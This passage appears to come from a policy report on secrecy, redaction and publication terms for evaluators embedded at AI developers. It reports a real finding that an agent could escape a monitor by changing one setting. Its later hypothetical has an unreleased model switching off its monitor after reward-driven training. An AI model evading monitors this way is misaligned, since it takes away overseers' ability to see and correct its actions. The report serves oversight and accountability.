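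The ban does little about what researchers remember. A researcher could finish work at OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday with what she had learned still fresh. The ban could also make evaluations worse, because some of the most useful findings come from comparing developers. For instance, METR's conclusion about written reasoning in the four-developer pilot required someone to consider confidential evidence about all four companies. If an evaluator kept its teams strictly separate, each team could still report a yes or a no, but nobody could check that they had applied the same standard.

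Developers can also control individuals by deciding who may work on an evaluation. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team before the pilot starts, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has this power over "many" of its assessors' staff. Such checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. They also give an evaluator's employees a personal reason to be more discreet than any NDA requires, since a researcher whom OpenAI distrusts could lose the assignment without breaking a rule.

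### After someone leaves, and who pays for a leak

Suppose a researcher tests an OpenAI checkpoint for a non-profit in March 2026, leaves in May and joins a competing developer in July. The non-profit still owes OpenAI secrecy. Her own duty depends mainly on what she signed with the non-profit, and that agreement may run for a different period. Under terms like those in the Researcher excerpt, the non-profit's duty would mostly end in March 2028. If her agreement had no end date, she could still be required to keep quiet about results that her former colleagues were free to publish. If it ended when she left, OpenAI would have to rely on trade secret law or a claim against the non-profit.

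Neither METR's outline nor Apollo's 2025 norms address what former staff may disclose. METR describes removing people's access to its systems and reviewing access periodically, which protects files but doesn't prevent people from disclosing what they remember. OpenAI's contract excerpts set no separate period for an evaluator's employees or for people who have left. How long any former evaluator must stay silent is therefore unconfirmed.

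OpenAI's professional services rules require a firm to end a departing employee's access within one business day. If OpenAI manages the account, the firm must notify OpenAI within two hours. By default, the firm keeps confidential data for seven years before destroying it, and OpenAI may inspect the firm's compliance for a year after the agreement ends. None of these periods determines how long the employee's own duty of secrecy lasts.

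Cooling-off periods, during which someone may not take certain work, are a common way to handle job changes. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include the heading "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods", but the length of these periods and the moves they cover are unconfirmed. They might protect OpenAI's secrets by keeping an assessor from going straight to a rival, and might also protect the assessment by keeping people from moving between OpenAI and the organisations that assess it.

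In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations, for an employment check that he says misses recent jobs and pending offers. In his satirical example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. An NDA does not address this threat to independence, because if the evaluator takes the job, the company's secrets stay inside the company and it has even less reason to object.

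The published terms on who pays for a leak apply to firms. Under the professional services rules, a firm must report even a suspected unauthorised disclosure to OpenAI within 24 hours and reimburse reasonable remediation costs, up to any limit on liability in its contract. An employee's careless remark could count as such a disclosure. METR records its own confidentiality lapses, but it is unconfirmed whether it has to report them to the developer concerned.

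The only consequence these rules mention for individual employees is disciplinary action by the firm "where appropriate". The rules do not make employees personally liable to OpenAI, although the separate agreements that employees sign might. Bounty hunters are more exposed because they contract directly with OpenAI. The published programme pages do not state what OpenAI could claim from someone who breaks that contract.

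## Terms that evaluators and researchers propose

Evaluators have mostly negotiated these contracts in private, one developer at a time, without a standard agreement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Between September and November 2026, several evaluators and researchers published the terms they thought embedded assessments should have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September paper by Charnock and colleagues, covers disclosure in the most detail. Most of its authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

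### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues assume that the developer always receives the evaluator's full findings in private. They then compare four levels of public disclosure.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Very little |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer's name, and the review's purpose and dates | Questions about what the evaluator found |
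| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, with little of the evidence | Embarrassment, legal trouble and public pressure to act |
| A detailed report | The same, plus the methods, specific findings, evidence and reasoning | The same, with a greater chance of exposing a vulnerability or trade secret |

A statement that says only that a review took place can mislead, because readers may assume the developer passed. A summary report avoids this, but the developer and evaluator may disagree about which findings to include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which a developer might want to leave out because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

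For both kinds of report, they suggest giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator would control the text and could print any unresolved disagreement beside the finding. The developer could publish a response stating which recommendations it would adopt, who would be responsible and on what timetable.

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months that state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. California's SB 53 sets the same default interval for developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use.

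The developer's right to redact would be "narrowly defined", but how narrowly is unclear. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits to those proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which let a developer remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" could describe almost any fact about how a company trains its models. As in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but it could remove much of the evidence.

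### An exit that leaves a record

Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause under which the developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement.

Suppose an evaluator spends February inside a company, testing how it monitors its AI agents, and the company then uses the clause. Outsiders would know that the evaluator had examined the monitoring in February and that no findings had appeared. A journalist could ask why, and a customer could be more sceptical of the company's claims about its monitoring. In METR's four-developer pilot, a company could withdraw without leaving even this record.

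The record becomes more informative as reviews are repeated. If a company hosts a review every quarter and blocks one report, readers can see the gap. They will probably suspect that the missing report was unfavorable, since a company with good results has little reason to hide them. This suspicion gives companies a reason not to use the clause, but it will sometimes be unfair, because a company might block a report only after failing to agree with the evaluator on how to protect a trade secret.

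The paper does not specify how much the remaining statement must reveal. The statement would give the purpose and dates, but it would not have to disclose that the developer had used the clause. Readers might therefore assume that the report was late, or that the parties had planned to publish only a statement. The purpose could also be described vaguely, for example as "a review of internal safeguards" rather than "a test of whether agents can switch off their monitors".

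Charnock and colleagues suggest the exit clause as a way to attract reluctant developers, but they do not include it in their recommendations. The clause would conflict with their call for guarantees that developers cannot block an evaluator's findings.

The Hugging Face investigation is a precedent for protecting a minimum of disclosure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

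### What evaluators ask for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. Its open letter, *Minimum conditions for embedding evaluators*, endorses embedded assessments if certain conditions are met. Charnock and colleagues cite the letter in support of giving evaluators full editorial control, disclosing and managing conflicts of interest, and banning significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the results.

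Full editorial control is incompatible with the approval right in OpenAI's Supplier excerpts and with Anthropic's lowest level of access. It is less clearly incompatible with an exit clause, because the developer could block a report even if the evaluator controlled every word of it.

The condition on commercial ties also affects secrecy, because an evaluator that does other business with a developer has more to lose by disputing a redaction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* raises this concern about Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic funds the work directly and has had a wider partnership with Accenture since December 2025, which includes a shared business group. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess would not exclude such a relationship.

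METR published its proposal for assessing models' alignment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced METR's new access. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that outside experimenters should ideally get about as much access to a developer's systems as its own staff have when they work on similar problems. This would cover the company's simulation tools and the code it uses to train models. Evaluators with that access would see some of the material that developers most want to protect, so the rules on redaction would matter more. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal includes such rules.

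In May, METR wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards than its pilot did for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. In July, it published a post on investigating misalignment incidents, which also covers how evaluators should share their findings.

When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, Tom's Guide reports. This is close to the reverse of OpenAI's approval right. One drawback is that readers cannot tell which wording came from the developer unless the evaluator marks the edits.

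On 3 November, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which it describes as a framework centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In a claim-based assessment, the evaluator tests specific statements about a developer's models or safeguards. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, agreed later that month, tests four such claims. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

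Publishing the claims in advance makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result completely. If Apollo's report covered only three of the four claims, readers would notice and ask about the fourth. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. A list of claims helps less with problems that nobody anticipated, such as a security flaw that an evaluator notices while testing something else. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for unexpected problems as well.

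It is unconfirmed how many of the pilot's publication terms come from Apollo's principles. OpenAI may have requested the attestation rule for employee conversations, for example. The proposals are also not fully independent, since three of Apollo's leaders, including its chief executive, gave feedback on the Charnock paper.

The proposals differ most clearly on timing. Charnock and colleagues ask for quarterly reports, while Apollo agreed to two reports from a four-month pilot. It is unconfirmed whether the open letter, METR's October proposal or Apollo's principles set a publication deadline.

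### The developers' case and the replies

Developers have good reason to worry about what embedded evaluators learn. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone working in a developer's offices may overhear conversations or see systems outside the assessment. Evaluators can also pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem, which they cannot return or delete when they leave. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared such information would reach their rivals.

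Some findings are dangerous to publish, at least for a while. During its three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that one monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting, which altered the label. If METR had published this before Anthropic fixed it, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could have used the same method.

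An NDA would not necessarily keep an evaluator's records, such as a candid safety assessment, from people suing the developer. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

While participation is voluntary, a developer can avoid all of these risks, and keep its safety problems private, by not inviting evaluators. Strict publication terms could therefore penalise more open companies and discourage others from participating. This is probably the developers' best argument for keeping some control over what evaluators publish.

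Charnock and colleagues address the concern about trade secrets mainly by restricting what evaluators can take off site. Evaluators could work on company laptops, with their activity logged and their notes reviewed by lawyers. In US patent cases, experts examine an opponent's source code on secured computers without taking copies away. Controls like these would let a developer protect its files without deciding what the evaluator concludes.

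They do less about what evaluators remember, so the paper also suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators join a competitor. It argues that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. The comparison is fair, but the restrictions may be hard to impose. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The paper's banking example is a federal law that bars certain senior examiners from working for banks they supervised, but does not prevent them from taking secrets to a different bank.

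For security flaws, delaying publication is better than permanent secrecy. Evaluators could recommend how long the developer should have to fix a problem, and later check whether it did. The delay need not be long. Anthropic took less than a day to fix another bug METR found, which had left some agents unmonitored. When faced with a legal demand for information, an evaluator usually has to warn the developer, and it could also promise to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

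Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide no assurance. They suggest that a company may improve its reputation by accepting scrutiny and showing how it fixes problems. This is a weak incentive for a company that expects bad findings.

Legal requirements would better address the risk that developers respond to strict publication terms by inviting no evaluators. The paper cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. Developers could not avoid this audit by rejecting the publication terms, although the audit need not involve embedded evaluators.

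Some evidence also suggests that strict terms do not drive every developer away. Anthropic gave METR deep access without keeping a veto over METR's findings, though it had known METR for years. OpenAI has said that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information, which is close to what the evaluators want. The remaining dispute is largely over what information counts as sensitive and who decides.

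### One finding under two options

A hypothetical case shows what these choices mean for a reader. In February 2027, an evaluator spends four weeks at a developer, testing how it monitors its AI agents. An unreleased model switches off its monitor in 14 of 200 test tasks, and the developer's staff receive alerts for only three of these. The evaluator traces the behaviour to a training exercise that rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means. The developer plans to release the model in May as Heron. The developer considers the tests unrealistic and has refused to let the evaluator test the monitor on live work.

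The table compares a bare statement with a detailed report that is subject to narrow redactions.

| Sentence the evaluator wants to print | Bare statement | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 26 February 2027, we assessed how this developer monitors its AI agents. | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased model switched off its monitor in 14 of 200 test tasks, and staff received alerts for three of them. | No | Yes |
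| The developer plans to release the model in May as Heron. | No | No, if the developer redacts it as commercially sensitive |
| The model switched off the monitor by editing this settings file. | No | No, if the developer redacts it as security-sensitive |
| A training exercise probably caused the behaviour. | No | Yes, though the developer may redact details of the exercise |
| The developer removed evidence that readers would need to check our conclusion about the cause. | No | Yes |
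| The developer did not let us test the monitor on live work. | No | Yes |
| The developer considers our tests unrealistic. | No | Yes |

If the parties agreed on a detailed report and the developer then used the exit clause, the public would get only the bare statement.

If the developer argues that even the existence of an unreleased model is commercially sensitive, the evaluator could write "a model" and keep the rest of the sentence, so readers would still learn about the monitoring failure. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is stricter, since it bars results from internal-only models even if the models are unnamed.

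In May, the developer releases Heron. With only the bare statement, customers can use the model but still cannot learn that it switched off its monitor. With the detailed report, they have known since the spring that one of the developer's models did this, but perhaps not that it was Heron. The evaluator would need permission to identify the model as Heron, unless its contract lifted that redaction at release.

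Charnock and colleagues discuss rules for how long evaluators may keep their notes, but not a fixed term for secrecy or a release trigger. It is unconfirmed whether the open letter, METR's October proposal or Apollo's principles include either. A release trigger would suit the finding about Heron better than it would suit a weakness in the monitoring system, because the developer might keep using that system. A fixed term would cover both, and evaluators could use quarterly reports to restore passages that no longer need protection.
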